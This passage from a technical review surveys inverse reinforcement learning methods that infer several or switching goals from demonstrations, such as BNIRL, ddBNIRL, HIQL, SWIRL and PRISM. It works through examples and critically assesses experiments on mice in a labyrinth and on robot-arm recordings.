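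In the simplest test, a walker headed for (10, 12), then (2, 17), then (2, 2), choosing each new subgoal only after reaching the previous one. Averaged over 25 runs, the number of recorded actions that the learned policy got wrong reached its minimum after about 40 rounds of redrawing. After 100 rounds, the three correct squares were the most probable subgoals.

The labels of some steps had still not settled, which Michini and How explain by saying that the subgoals of these steps were somewhat ambiguous, as happens when one step brings the walker closer to two subgoals. More rounds may not help, because if ten steps each fit two subgoals equally well, there are 1,024 ways to label them, and a sampler that works properly will keep moving among these. The subgoal locations are therefore more reliable than the exact boundaries between groups.

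This was also an easy test, because the expert followed subgoals without making mistakes and every subgoal was on the list of candidates. The result shows that the procedure can recover the right answer when its assumptions hold.

Michini gives some evidence that the choice of η need not matter much. He used the restaurant process to group points drawn from five overlapping clouds on a plane. The sampler found the right number of clouds within 20 rounds, and the final groups were almost identical for values of η from 1 to 10,000. But η may matter more for behaviour, because one step often gives much less information about its subgoal than a point's position gives about its cloud.

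### Why BNIRL cannot predict actions in new places

Shuffling all the steps of a recording would not change BNIRL's results, because neither its prior nor its action probabilities depend on order. Michini and How consider this an advantage, because the result doesn't depend on where each demonstration starts. The method can also use separate observations without timestamps for the same reason.

The disadvantage appears when the observer wants to predict what the expert will do in a new place. The observer must first decide which subgoal applies there. Michini and How suggest considering every possible action in the new state and choosing the group with the highest total weight. For group j, this total is

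Σ n_j P(a | s, g_j) = n_j, with the sum running over all actions a

The action probabilities for any subgoal add up to 1, so only the size of each group affects its subgoal's probability in a new square. Suppose the three groups in a walk contain 30, 20 and 10 steps, and η = 1. The prior gives them probabilities of about 49%, 33% and 16% in every new square, with the rest going to a new subgoal. BNIRL therefore assigns the highest probability to the largest group's subgoal, even when the expert is right beside the smallest group's path. Šošić and colleagues conclude that BNIRL can extract subgoals but has no reasonable way to generalise the behaviour.

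Michini and colleagues (2015) later developed the idea of following the subgoals as waypoints into a fuller procedure. As Šošić and colleagues describe it, the method turns each subgoal into an option, a policy with rules for where it may start and where it ends. It sets these rules from the distances to the subgoals and the order of events in the demonstration.

This solves part of the problem. A robot can start from a new place, head for a suitable subgoal and continue with the next one, and it no longer chooses a subgoal only because it has the most steps. But the waypoint method uses BNIRL's groups unchanged, so if BNIRL has explained a stray movement with a separate subgoal, the robot will have an unnecessary waypoint to visit. The order of events could have helped identify the movement as a slip, but the method uses it only after BNIRL has chosen the subgoals.

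The procedure also needs the subgoals to have a single order. If one person collects a cup and then a plate, while another collects the plate first, BNIRL can find both subgoals, but the two demonstrations give conflicting orders. A set of observations without timestamps gives no order at all. The expert must also have reached each subgoal, or come close to it, for the visiting order to be defined.

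The waypoint method also needs a measure of distance between states, which can be difficult to choose. Physical distance may work for positions in a room, but a state can also be abstract, such as the arrangement of pieces in a puzzle. Šošić and colleagues make these criticisms to motivate their own method, but most of them follow directly from how BNIRL works.

### Linking nearby places and moments

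Šošić and colleagues replace the restaurant prior with a distance-dependent version. Customers no longer choose tables. Each customer chooses another customer to sit with, or chooses to sit alone, and everyone connected by a chain of these choices shares a table. The probability that item i links to item j is

P(i links to j) ∝ f(distance from i to j)

where f gives nearby items a higher score than distant ones. A parameter ν takes the place of this score when an item links to itself. All the items joined by links form one group and have the same subgoal. The method is called distance-dependent BNIRL, or ddBNIRL, and it has two versions. In ddBNIRL-T the items are recorded steps and the distance between them is the time between them, while in ddBNIRL-S the items are states.

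The temporal version, ddBNIRL-T, makes a goal more likely to persist. Suppose an expert has taken 30 steps towards A and then three towards B. BNIRL's prior makes A ten times as likely as B for the next step, because A's group is ten times as large. Suppose also that ddBNIRL-T halves the score with each step of separation, so f(1) = 1/2, f(2) = 1/4 and so on. If we count only the new step's links to earlier steps, the scores add up to 0.875 for the three steps of B and about 0.125 for the 30 steps of A, which makes B seven times as likely as A.

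Suppose the next action is slightly odd, with a probability of 0.4 if the goal is A and 0.2 if it is B. If we ignore the possibility of a new subgoal, BNIRL gives A a probability of about 95% and treats the step as a return to the old goal. ddBNIRL-T gives B about 78% and treats the step as a small deviation. If the expert really has gone back to A, the following steps will also fit A better, and together they can outweigh the prior. But ddBNIRL-T may miss a real change of goal that lasts only a step or two.

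Links also make the search more efficient. BNIRL relabels one step at a time, so to merge two groups of 20 steps it must move many steps separately, and the intermediate groupings may all be improbable. In ddBNIRL, one new link can merge two whole groups, and removing one can split a group. When a new link would merge groups C and D, the method multiplies the link's score by

L(C and D together) / [L(C) × L(D)]

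where L is the probability of all the actions in a group, averaged over the possible subgoals. The ratio compares one shared subgoal with two separate ones. For example, suppose the only possible subgoals are x and y, which are equally likely beforehand. The actions in C have a probability of 0.08 under x and 0.02 under y, and those in D have probabilities of 0.06 and 0.04. Then L(C) and L(D) are both 0.05, and L for the merged group is (0.08 × 0.06 + 0.02 × 0.04) / 2 = 0.0028. The ratio is 1.12, so the actions slightly favour merging. If D's probabilities were instead 0.02 under x and 0.08 under y, the ratio would fall to 0.64.

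ddBNIRL averages over the possible subgoals instead of choosing one location for each group. Šošić and colleagues applied it to the three-subgoal walk that Michini and How had used, and it divided the walk into smoother segments than BNIRL did. On one segment the walker went round the right-hand end of a wall. Many squares above the wall were plausible subgoals for this segment, but those to the upper left were not, since a walker heading there would probably have gone round the left-hand end.

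ddBNIRL also replaces the softmax rule with the version that uses normalised Q-values, and it can work without a record of the expert's actions. If the observer has only successive states and knows the transition probabilities, an extra sampling step infers which actions the expert probably took.

In ddBNIRL-S, the distance from state i to state j is the hitting time, the expected number of steps an agent needs to get from i to j when it follows the best policy for reaching j. If a move to the next square works with probability 0.7 and otherwise leaves the agent in place, that square is 1/0.7 ≈ 1.4 steps away. Two squares on opposite sides of a long wall may be a few centimetres apart but many steps apart. The distance can also depend on direction, as with a ledge that an agent can jump down from but not climb.

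This definition needs no physical map, so it also applies to abstract states. It adds little computation because the method has already found the best policy for each candidate subgoal. If the method evaluates that policy with a reward of −1 for each step before arrival, the expected total is minus the hitting time.

Every state has a link in ddBNIRL-S, including states that the expert never visited. An unvisited square will usually join a group of nearby squares and take on their subgoal, so the method can predict the expert's action there. If a link's score fell to zero with distance, two distant regions would find it hard to share a subgoal, even if the expert approached the same place from both. Šošić and colleagues therefore suggest adding a small constant to the score of every link when a task is likely to require distant regions to share a subgoal.

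With ddBNIRL-T, the observer still has to know which phase of the task the expert is in, because the same square may belong to several phases. ddBNIRL-S gives each square one subgoal, which makes prediction easier, but it cannot describe an expert whose goal at a given square changes over time. Both versions gave sensible results on the three-subgoal walk because each leg occupied its own part of the grid. Choosing between them requires some prior idea of whether the expert's goal depends on place or time.

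### Tests on a robot arm

Šošić and colleagues also tested both versions on movements that a person demonstrated by guiding a KUKA robot arm by hand. The arm has seven joints, but the researchers used only the horizontal position of its end. They kept five positions per second, divided the area into small squares and reduced each step to one of eight compass directions. They reused the simple transition model from the grid tests, partly to find out whether the method could tolerate an inaccurate model.

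In one task, the arm visited several marked positions and returned to its start. The researchers gave ddBNIRL-S four demonstrations on a grid of 432 squares. The method divided the area into regions that matched the parts of the task, and its policy followed the cycle smoothly. Its uncertainty was much higher in the middle, where nobody had demonstrated anything. A learner could use this uncertainty to request another demonstration there, whereas a single best policy would have given an action without indicating that uncertainty.

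The comparison between ddBNIRL-T and BNIRL used eight recorded data sets. Some paths never crossed themselves, and others crossed a few times. The longest contained many overlapping parts, such as the strokes of a flower, which only their timing could separate. The researchers divided each recording by hand and took the end of each segment as its true subgoal. At every moment, they measured the distance between the labelled subgoal and the one each method inferred from the whole recording.

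The error for each data set was the median of these distances. In most data sets, ddBNIRL-T's error was about one grid square, or 1 cm. On these real movements, its error was on average more than 70% lower than BNIRL's, and the segments it found were visibly closer to the labelled ones.

Both methods had much larger errors around the labelled goal changes, and Šošić and colleagues chose the median error partly to reduce the influence of these errors. This is reasonable because the exact moment of a change is somewhat subjective, but a method could be badly wrong for 40% of a recording and still have a small median error. The result is therefore good evidence that ddBNIRL-T can locate the main subgoals, but much weaker evidence that it can detect when the expert switches between them.

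The study also doesn't show how much of the improvement came from linking nearby moments. ddBNIRL-T also used the normalised choice rule, which should help to locate subgoals by itself, and Šošić and colleagues credit both changes. Testing BNIRL with the new choice rule and its old prior would have separated the two effects.

Hand labels can show whether a method divides a movement roughly as a person would. They expose obvious failures well, such as breaking a smooth stroke into many short pieces, and they allow a fair comparison of two methods tested against the same labels. They cannot establish that the demonstrator had those subgoals in mind. One person might label a petal of the flower as a single stroke, while another might mark a subgoal at its tip, and the recording would fit both labellings. A method that agreed with one would seem wrong when judged by the other.

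In this study, the researchers who developed the method also made the labels, and they assumed that the demonstrator had reached every subgoal. The labels are most convincing for the task with marked positions, because the markers show where the arm was supposed to go, so nobody had to infer it from the path. For the other movements, having the demonstrator write down the intended targets before recording would have helped.

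## Models of when an agent changes its goal

The temporal version of ddBNIRL assumes that goals usually persist from one moment to the next, but it doesn't model what makes an expert change its goal. Predicting the next goal requires such a model. Assumptions about switching also affect which rewards a method infers. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that if the reward function can change over time, the ambiguity of IRL can arise at every time step.

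Much of the recent work comes from neuroscience, where researchers want to know what animals are trying to do when nobody has set them a task. They often test their models on data from an experiment that Rosenberg and colleagues published in 2021. Ten mice on restricted water moved freely for seven hours through a dark labyrinth with 127 nodes, whose paths branch like a tree. A port at one dead end gave water at most once every 90 seconds. A second group of ten mice had no water restriction and no port.

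### Smoothly changing weights

Ashwood, Jha and Pillow (2022), in *Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior*, assume that a mouse's reward function is a blend of a few goal maps. Each map gives every node a fixed reward, and only the weights of the maps change:

r_t(s) = α₁(t) u₁(s) + … + α_K(t) u_K(s)

α_k(t) = α_k(t − 1) + a small random change

The reward for node s at time t is the sum of the maps' values at s, each multiplied by that map's weight at t, and each weight drifts from its previous value. For a 20-second trajectory, an unrestricted reward function with a separate reward for every node at every second would need 2,540 numbers, while two goal maps and their weights need 294.

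Ashwood and colleagues fitted this model, called dynamic IRL, to 200 trajectories from the thirsty mice. The fit to held-out trajectories began to level off at two maps. One map gave a high reward to the water port and the other to the entrance, or "home". The port was more rewarding at first, but home became more rewarding after about six seconds.

The main weakness is that all trajectories share the same weights at any given time. Ashwood and colleagues therefore had to first use a clustering algorithm to select trajectories with similar routes and timing. It is also hard to infer much about any one mouse from a smooth curve. If every mouse switched abruptly from water to home, but at different times, the shared weights could still change gradually.

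### A chain of intentions without memory

Zhu, De La Crompe and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation*, assume instead that the mouse has exactly one intention at a time. Their method, hierarchical inverse Q-learning (HIQL), treats the sequence of intentions as a Markov chain:

P(next intention is j | current intention is i) = Λ_ij

The chance of switching to a particular intention depends only on the agent's current intention. Suppose a mouse looking for water has a 5% chance of switching at each step. It will look for water for 20 steps on average, so the model can represent persistent goals. But the chance is still 5% after 100 steps, and it is no higher just after the mouse has drunk. This is a serious weakness if thirst and tiredness build up gradually or end with a particular event.

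HIQL fits its reward functions by expectation-maximisation, as the methods for sorting whole trajectories do, but it estimates an intention for each step.

HIQL predicted held-out moves better than dynamic IRL on the same 200 trajectories. Zhu and colleagues chose two intentions and named them "thirsty" and "tired". They conclude that intentions probably change in steps rather than smoothly.

This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the methods differ in other ways. In a simulation, HIQL also beat dynamic IRL when both had only one intention and so could not switch. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to how HIQL solves for the rewards. HIQL can also reward particular actions at a node, whereas a goal map rewards only the node. Some of HIQL's advantage in the labyrinth may therefore be unrelated to how intentions change.

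For the second group of mice, HIQL found an "exploring" intention that was more likely to end at the next step than to continue. By that estimate, it would last less than two steps on average, which is very short for an intention.

### Switching that depends on place and recent history

Ke, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency*, add two kinds of memory. Their method is called SWIRL, a name it shares with an earlier method for robots. The first addition lets the chance of switching depend on where the mouse is:

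P(next intention | current intention, current node)

A mouse at the port can therefore be more likely to stop looking for water than a mouse elsewhere. The second addition is a form of state augmentation. Within each intention, the reward can depend on the last few nodes as well as the current one:

reward = r_z(recent nodes, action)

where z is the current intention. In the main version, the recent nodes are the current one and the one before it.

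SWIRL doesn't need trajectories with similar timing, so Ke and colleagues could use much longer ones. They divided the recordings of the thirsty mice into 238 trajectories of 500 steps each and found three intentions, which they called water, home and explore. Both additions improved the fit to held-out data. In the full version, visits to the port consistently came near the end of a water segment. Simpler versions switched rapidly between intentions, and in some of their water segments the mouse never reached the port.

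The rewards in explore mode also depended on the previous node. On a scale from 0 to 1, a mouse already at the port got 1.0 for leaving and 0.4 for staying, while a mouse arriving from elsewhere got 0.7. This makes sense if mice have learned that the port is empty just after a drink.

SWIRL's weakness is that someone must choose the length of its memory, and only short memories are practical. If the 238 trajectories cover all of the recordings, the mice moved about every two seconds, so 90 seconds is more than 40 moves. The main version remembers only two nodes. Versions that remember three or four predicted held-out moves better still, though they divided the trajectories in much the same way.

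In a later paper, Zhu's group objects that remembering two nodes increases the number of states from 127 to 127² = 16,129. This exaggerates the problem, because a mouse can only arrive from a neighbouring node. The labyrinth has 126 links between nodes, so at most 379 of those pairs can occur, even allowing for pauses. Ke and colleagues fitted a version with a four-node memory in two to three hours, but fitting one with a 40-node memory would be much harder.

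### A network that reads the whole past

The later paper is by Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker (2026), who in *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* replace the fixed memory with a recurrent neural network. The network reads a trajectory one step at a time and carries forward a summary of what it has read. The method, PRISM, assumes that

P(intention k at step t) = the weight the network gives to k after reading steps 1 to t

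The network can learn which parts of the past matter, such as the time since the last drink or, in one simulation, how often the agent has met an obstacle.

PRISM starts with a chosen number of intentions, an untrained network and an initial reward function for each intention. It then alternates between estimating the intentions and improving the model. Each round has three stages.

First, PRISM estimates how likely each intention is at every recorded step. It multiplies the network's weight for the intention by the probability of the recorded action under that intention's reward function, then divides by the total. Suppose a mouse turns left at a junction, and the current model gives these numbers:

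| Intention | Network's weight | Probability of turning left | Product | Share of the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.42 | 0.86 |
| Home | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| Explore | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.08 |

Second, PRISM trains the network to bring its weights closer to the shares in the last column. For the labyrinth, it also penalises large changes in the weights from one step to the next. The length of the inferred segments therefore depends partly on the penalty strength the researchers choose.

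Third, PRISM fits the reward functions again. The left turn counts as 0.86 of a step for the water reward, 0.06 for home and 0.08 for explore. Suppose that, after this weighting, 80% of the water moves at the junction go left and 20% go right. Under the softmax choice rule with β = 1, the Q-values must then differ by

Q(left) − Q(right) = ln(0.8 / 0.2) ≈ 1.39

Similar equations for the other nodes and actions let PRISM calculate the rewards directly, without a long search. HIQL uses the same technique. The next round starts with the new network and rewards. On the labyrinth data, PRISM needed about 140 rounds, which took around five minutes on a laptop's graphics processor.

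PRISM's flexibility makes it hard to tell from a trained network what made the mouse switch. A more serious problem is that the network's input at each step includes the action the mouse has just taken. Suppose the mouse always turns left at a junction under one intention and right under another. If the input shows a left turn, the network can put all its weight on the first intention. The model then gives the left turn a probability of 1 without having predicted it. Using held-out trajectories does not prevent this, because the network's input includes their actions too.

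All four methods also simplify by calculating the best actions for the current reward function as though it would never change. They would therefore misinterpret the behaviour of a mouse that considered the way home when choosing its route to the water, like the expert who took the far door because it was nearer the desk.

### How well the models fit the mice

Sheng and colleagues used the same 238 trajectories as Ke and colleagues and measured fit by held-out log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the recorded actions, averaged over steps. Values closer to zero are better. The third column converts each score into a typical probability per action, assuming natural logarithms.

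| Number of intentions | Labyrinth score | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.87 | 42% |
| 2 | −0.76 | 47% |
| 3 | −0.65 | 52% |
| 4 | −0.59 | 56% |
| 5 | −0.55 | 58% |
| 6 | −0.52 | 59% |

Sheng and colleagues report a score of −0.73 for SWIRL with three intentions, which corresponds to a probability of about 48% per action. PRISM scores clearly higher, at −0.65, but the two scores may not measure the same thing. When SWIRL scores an action, it weights its intentions using only earlier steps, whereas PRISM's formulas imply that its weights come from a network that also receives the action being scored. A version of PRISM whose network received only earlier actions would give a fairer comparison.

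The type of network also matters. With three intentions, a model that used a transformer instead of the recurrent network scored −0.87, no better than a model with a single intention. Several intentions therefore improve the fit only if the model also learns when to use each one.

### One desire and a memory of time

The port's 90-second delay suggests another explanation for the switching. A mouse might always want water and have a mild interest in looking around. Just after a drink, it gains nothing by staying at the port, so it wanders off and comes back later. Its reward function could remain fixed if the state included the time since its last drink. In one-second steps, that would take 127 × 91 = 11,557 states.

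An observer who recorded only the nodes would see the mouse sometimes leave the port and sometimes head for it, and might infer separate intentions to drink and to explore. SWIRL's explore mode fits this explanation fairly well, since it still gives a substantial reward for arriving at the port.

The scores above cannot rule this out. The model with one intention uses only the current node, so the scores compare several intentions with a single intention that has no memory. They do not include a model with one reward function that also uses the time since the last drink.

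The delay cannot explain all the switching, because the second group of mice had no port. Dynamic IRL and HIQL both found that these mice tended to explore first and go home later. A fixed reward function could also explain this if the state included how tired the mouse was. But tiredness is a condition of the mouse, not of the labyrinth, and many people would say that a tired mouse wants something different. So the two accounts again mostly describe the same behaviour in different ways.

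Researchers could test the delay-based explanation by changing the length of the delay. A longer delay would leave the mice thirstier, so thirst alone should bring them back sooner, but mice that had learned how the port works should stay away longer.

### Choosing the number of intentions

All four methods require the researcher to choose the number of intentions or goal maps. Researchers usually try several numbers and see which fits best, but in the labyrinth this has not produced an agreed number.

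Zhu and colleagues used the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which rewards a good fit and penalises extra parameters:

BIC = (number of parameters) × ln(number of steps) − 2 × ln(likelihood)

Lower values are better, and the model with two intentions had the lowest. Ke and colleagues, who used the longer trajectories, found that the fit improved little after four intentions. The fourth mainly split the "explore" intention into two similar parts, so they presented three for simplicity. Sheng and colleagues also chose three. They argue that the experiment has two obvious events, drinking and going home, and that the gains level off from four. However, their score improves with every added intention up to six.

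A rough BIC calculation for PRISM gives another answer and would favour five intentions. Each added intention needs 508 rewards, one for each of four actions at 127 nodes, and 129 more network parameters. With 119,000 steps, the penalty for these is about 7,400. Going from four intentions to five improves the likelihood term on the training data by about 10,500, more than the penalty, but going from five to six improves it by only about 6,000.

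The disagreement is even clearer for robots. Sheng and colleagues applied PRISM to BridgeData V2, a collection of recordings of people controlling a robot arm remotely. They used a vision network to turn each camera image into a list of numbers, then grouped similar images into 2,048 states and similar movements into 32 actions.

| Number of intentions | Robot score | Improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.52 | |
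| 2 | −1.81 | 0.71 |
| 3 | −1.43 | 0.38 |
| 4 | −1.17 | 0.26 |
| 5 | −0.97 | 0.20 |
| 6 | −0.82 | 0.15 |

Adding intentions keeps improving the fit, but by smaller amounts. Sheng and colleagues nevertheless chose four intentions because these were easy to interpret: approaching or leaving an object, grasping it, carrying it, and idling. With five or more, the segments became very short, and some of the new intentions only captured brief adjustments of the gripper.

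This is a sensible choice for describing the recordings, but it is weaker evidence that the operators had four goals. "Idle" is not much of a goal, and "grasp" may be little more than a label for closing the gripper, particularly since the network takes the current action as input.

Held-out data protect against fitting random noise, but over-segmentation can still improve held-out fit when an extra intention captures a real pattern that has nothing to do with goals. A mouse that has been moving away from the entrance will probably keep doing so at the next junction. If the state records only the junction, a model with separate "inward" and "outward" intentions will predict the mouse's moves better than a model with one intention, even if the mouse wants the same thing throughout. Extra intentions could also capture the habits of particular mice, since the training and held-out trajectories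 come from the same ten animals.

HIQL, SWIRL and PRISM all let rewards depend on actions, so a reward function can simply copy a policy. We can therefore learn from the fit how many policies help predict the behaviour, but those policies may not reflect different goals.

HIQL's results on a simpler task illustrate the difference. Nine mice chose repeatedly between two spouts, only one of which gave water. Once a mouse was usually choosing correctly, the water moved to the other spout. BIC supported two or three intentions, and Zhu and colleagues chose three because that made more biological sense. In "exploitation", the mice mostly stayed with a spout that had just given water and switched after a failure, and 86% of their choices were correct. In "disengaged", they chose more or less at random after a failure. In "exploration", they tended to switch whether or not they had just got water.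 These intentions may be three strategies for reaching one goal, since a mouse that tries the other spout to find out whether the water has moved still wants water.

Zhu and colleagues defend choosing the number of goals by hand because it lets researchers decide how much detail they want. This reason makes more sense if the model is meant to summarise the mouse's behaviour than if it is meant to count the mouse's goals.

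Even when the number of intentions is fixed, a model's fit may not be enough to determine what they are. Sheng and colleagues also tried a version of PRISM with an explicit rule for moving between intentions. In preliminary tests, this version fitted about as well as the original, but its reward maps were harder to interpret.

### Continuous movement and slow change

The labyrinth and robot studies divide behaviour into a limited number of states and actions before they look for intentions. This loses detail, especially for an animal moving freely. *Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling* (2025) instead describes continuous behaviour as a changing mixture of reusable patterns of movement, or motifs. Its reward function has the form

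r(s, a, t) = φ(s, a) · w(t)

where φ lists features of the state and action, and w(t) gives their weights at time t. This resembles dynamic IRL, with features in place of goal maps.

The method covers both mice in a maze and mice moving freely, but calculating the rewards requires a value function that is tractable only for discrete states. The paper therefore examines the inferred rewards only in its discrete experiments. For free movement, the motifs describe how a mouse moves but not what it wants.

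A newer method allows goals to change both abruptly and gradually. In *Inferring the evolving objectives that organize animal behavior*, Jha, Shi and colleagues (2026) found that mice hunting crickets switched between a few objectives during a trial. In mice learning a labyrinth with cues, the inferred rewards changed as the mice learned. This suggests that whether goals change smoothly or in steps may depend on the timescale. A hungry mouse could switch between chasing and eating in a second, while the value it puts on a cue changes over days.

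Jha and colleagues also used their models to generate long stretches of behaviour, which reproduced important features of what the mice did. This is a harder test than predicting the next action from a real history, because the model's errors affect the later actions it generates.

### Checking intentions against the brain

Measurements other than behaviour could provide more independent evidence. Ke and colleagues applied SWIRL to recordings of mice in an empty arena. The recordings also tracked dopamine, a chemical messenger involved in reward, in part of the brain. The data described each mouse's behaviour as a sequence of short units such as sniffing, grooming and pausing. SWIRL learned a reward for each change from one unit to another under each of five intentions.

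The correlations between these rewards and average dopamine levels were 0.40, 0.04, 0.18, 0.48 and 0.27. SWIRL inferred the rewards without the dopamine data, so the two highest correlations are encouraging. But even at 0.48, the rewards account for only about 23% of the variation in dopamine, and for the second intention the correlation is close to zero.

The dopamine results also give no clear reason to prefer a model that switches between intentions. *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) analysed data from the same experiment by describing each reward as a range of possible values, without switching between reward functions. Its average rewards had a correlation of about 0.3 with dopamine, while SWIRL's five correlations average 0.27. The studies prepared the data differently, so this comparison does not show that either method is better.

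These correlations also don't show whether SWIRL correctly identified when the mouse's intention changed. Researchers could test this by checking whether brain activity changes at the inferred switches and stays the same when the mouse changes direction within one inferred intention.

Changing what the animals want would be a more direct check. The labyrinth experiment comes close to this by comparing thirsty mice with mice that were not thirsty, and dynamic IRL found a water map only for the thirsty group. But only that group had a water port, so any method that tracked where the mice went could have found the difference. Giving both groups the same port would show whether the inferred desire for water depends on thirst.

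## When assuming one reward misattributes intentions

Nobody knows for certain what the mice in the labyrinth wanted, so researchers cannot tell from the recordings when a method that assumes one reward function gets an animal's intentions wrong. Simulated experts are more useful for this because the researchers chose the experts' goals and can compare them with the goals the method infers.

A method can predict the wrong actions. It can also predict the right actions but infer the wrong goal, like an observer who thinks someone wants to be at a door when they only want to reach the desk behind it. Or it can miss the expert's goals altogether by mistaking an expert who deliberately switches between goals for one who doesn't care where they go, or who cares but keeps making mistakes.

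How serious each failure is depends on what the reward function is for. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish using IRL to imitate an expert from using it to learn the expert's motives. Inferring the wrong goal does no harm in imitation if the learner still acts well, but it defeats the purpose when the aim is to learn someone's motives. Most experiments measure only how well the learner acts.

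### An agent that shuttles along a corridor

Suppose an agent walks from cell 1 to cell 5 of a corridor, walks back to cell 1 and starts again. It can't stand still, and at each end it can only turn back, so it has a choice only in cells 2, 3 and 4. It passes through each of these cells once in each direction on every lap. An observer who ignores the order of events will therefore see it go left and right equally often in each of them.

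A stationary policy must give the agent a fixed probability p of going right in each middle cell. The average log-probability of the recorded choices there is

½ ln p + ½ ln(1 − p)

The average log-likelihood per choice is highest when the policy goes right with probability p = ½, where it equals ln ½ ≈ −0.69. A policy that goes right 90% of the time scores −1.20, because it gives the leftward moves on every return trip a probability of only 10%.

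A flat reward function, which gives every cell the same reward, produces exactly this 50/50 policy under the softmax choice rule. No other reward on cells fits better. The only others that fit as well alternate between two values from cell to cell. These give the agent no reason to prefer either direction, since every step takes it from an odd cell to an even one or back.

The observer might insist that the agent wants to be in cell 5 and use the recording to estimate β, the parameter for how reliably the agent chooses well. The best estimate is then β = 0, which means the agent's wish to reach cell 5 has no effect on its choices. The observer can conclude that the agent is indifferent or incompetent, but the agent never wastes a step.

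Two goals explain the behaviour. The agent heads for cell 5 until it arrives, then for cell 1 until it arrives. With the normalised choice rule and β = ln 9, each recorded choice has a probability of 0.9, for a score of −0.11, and a higher β brings the score as close to zero as we like. Ten laps contain 60 choices, and at β = ln 9 the two goals make them about 2 × 10¹⁵ times as likely as the flat reward does. This shortens the description of the choices by 51 bits, while naming two of the five cells adds fewer than five bits. A fixed reward function would do equally well if the state included which end the agent visited last.

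Some common checks would miss the problem. On each lap, the agent visits every middle cell twice and each end once. An agent moving at random would, in the long run, visit the cells in the same proportions, so a method that compared only visit frequencies would find a perfect match. The difference is obvious if the observer generates new behaviour from the fitted policy. The random agent takes 16 steps on average to get from one end to the other, while the real one always takes four.

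An uneven mixture of goals leads to a different mistake, in which the observer treats the less frequent goal as error. Suppose the observer misses some return trips and records seven crossings to the right for every three to the left. The agent then appears to go right 70% of the time in each middle cell. A reward function that favours the right end can reproduce this if the agent is careless, so the observer would interpret every trip to the left as a series of errors.

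### Tests in which the researchers knew the reward

In Michini and How's six-feature test, the expert had a single reward function, and the single-reward and subgoal methods tied. In their loop test, the three single-reward methods failed to converge, while both versions of BNIRL found the four true subgoals.

BNIRL therefore did no worse when its assumption about the expert was false, whereas the other methods failed when their own assumptions were false. This is a real advantage, but the comparison favours BNIRL because the loop demonstrations came from an expert much like the one it assumes, and no other method had a state that included the last place visited. In the six-feature test, BNIRL also misdescribed the expert's motives, since that expert had no subgoals.

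A single reward function fails to explain the loop and the corridor for different reasons. The legs of the loop mostly cover different squares, so a stationary policy could copy most of the walk, but no reward based on squares alone can make going round the loop strictly better than stopping. The single-reward methods failed to converge there, so the researchers could at least see that something was wrong. In the corridor, a method could easily converge on the flat reward, with no sign of a problem.

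Šošić and colleagues ran a larger comparison on randomly generated problems with 100 states and 10 actions. They drew the transition probabilities so that each action usually had only a few likely results, and taking the same action twice from the same state would lead to the same next state about half the time. They gave randomly chosen states rewards between 0 and 1 and the other states none. They varied the number of rewarded states to test both sparse and dense rewards.

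The simulated expert took the best action 90% of the time and a random worse one otherwise. Each demonstration lasted ten steps, and the methods saw only the states, not the actions. Šošić and colleagues scored the learned policy π by its normalised value loss:

loss = ‖V∗ − V^π‖ / ‖V∗‖

Here V∗ lists the value of every state under the optimal policy, V^π lists the values under the learned policy, and ‖ ‖ is the Euclidean length of a vector. In a problem with two states, if the optimal values were 10 and 8 and the learned policy's values were 9 and 8, the loss would be 1/√164, or about 0.08.

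The experiment was repeated 100 times for each setting. When few states had rewards, BNIRL and ddBNIRL-S, the version of ddBNIRL that gives each state a subgoal, clearly beat Abbeel and Ng's method and maximum entropy IRL, even with very few demonstrations. When more states had rewards, BNIRL did much worse. An extended version of BNIRL, which gave each state the subgoal of the nearest recorded step, also did worse, while ddBNIRL-S still did best.

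Every expert in the experiment had one fixed reward function, so this result is not evidence that experts have several goals. ddBNIRL-S performed better because it learned good policies from little data. The comparison with extended BNIRL suggests that much of its advantage came from using the distances between states during the search for subgoals rather than after it.

Like inverse learning error, the value loss cannot be used to detect a wrong motive. A competing policy recognition method from the same research group inferred no rewards or goals, and although it did poorly with few demonstrations, it became accurate with many. A good score is therefore weak evidence that a method has found the right goals.

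### One aim found and another missed

A newer experiment comes closer to measuring motives because it scores the expert's two intentions separately. Sheng and colleagues tested PRISM, their method that uses a recurrent network, on a simulated agent that could become frustrated. The agent moved around a 5 by 5 grid, where moves succeeded 90% of the time. It had one policy for heading to a goal in one corner and another for giving up and returning to the opposite corner.

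A hidden counter c kept track of how many barriers the agent had met, and the probability of switching was

P(switch) = the smaller of 0.15c and 0.9

The chance of a switch was 30% after two barriers and 90% from the sixth barrier onwards. The counter returned to zero after each switch. An observer who saw only the agent's current square could not tell how frustrated it was.

Sheng and colleagues generated 1,024 trajectories and compared PRISM with four other methods. Like PRISM, HIQL had two reward functions, but it switched between them without memory. The other three methods, including inverse action-value iteration (IAVI), had only one. PRISM also uses IAVI, a direct calculation, to fit each of its rewards. The table gives the average error in value for each intention, where zero is perfect.

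| Method | Reward functions | Error for "goal" | Error for "abandon" |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 2 | 2.40 | 5.60 |
| HIQL | 2 | 2.51 | 6.12 |
| IAVI | 1 | 2.06 | 6.74 |
| Maximum causal entropy | 1 | 5.32 | 6.67 |
| Maximum entropy | 1 | 6.61 | 6.76 |

According to the paper's main text, PRISM had the lowest error under both intentions, but in the table IAVI did better on "goal". The errors at the starting square show the same pattern, with IAVI off by 1.41 for "goal" and 9.20 for "abandon", compared with 1.74 and 6.02 for PRISM.

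IAVI's lead on "goal" is small, about the same size as the variation in PRISM's error between the five test splits (a standard deviation of 0.37), so the two methods can fairly be called equal on that intention. PRISM did improve on IAVI for "abandon", where its average error was 17% lower and its error at the starting square was 35% lower. But PRISM's error for "abandon" was still more than twice its error for "goal", so it recovered the second intention only roughly.

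The result is similar to the corridor with the missing return trips. If most of the agent's steps were towards the goal, the most common action in most squares would also be a step towards the goal. A single reward function could then describe that aim well and treat the retreats as mistakes. An assistant that relied on it would keep steering the agent towards the goal after the agent had given up.

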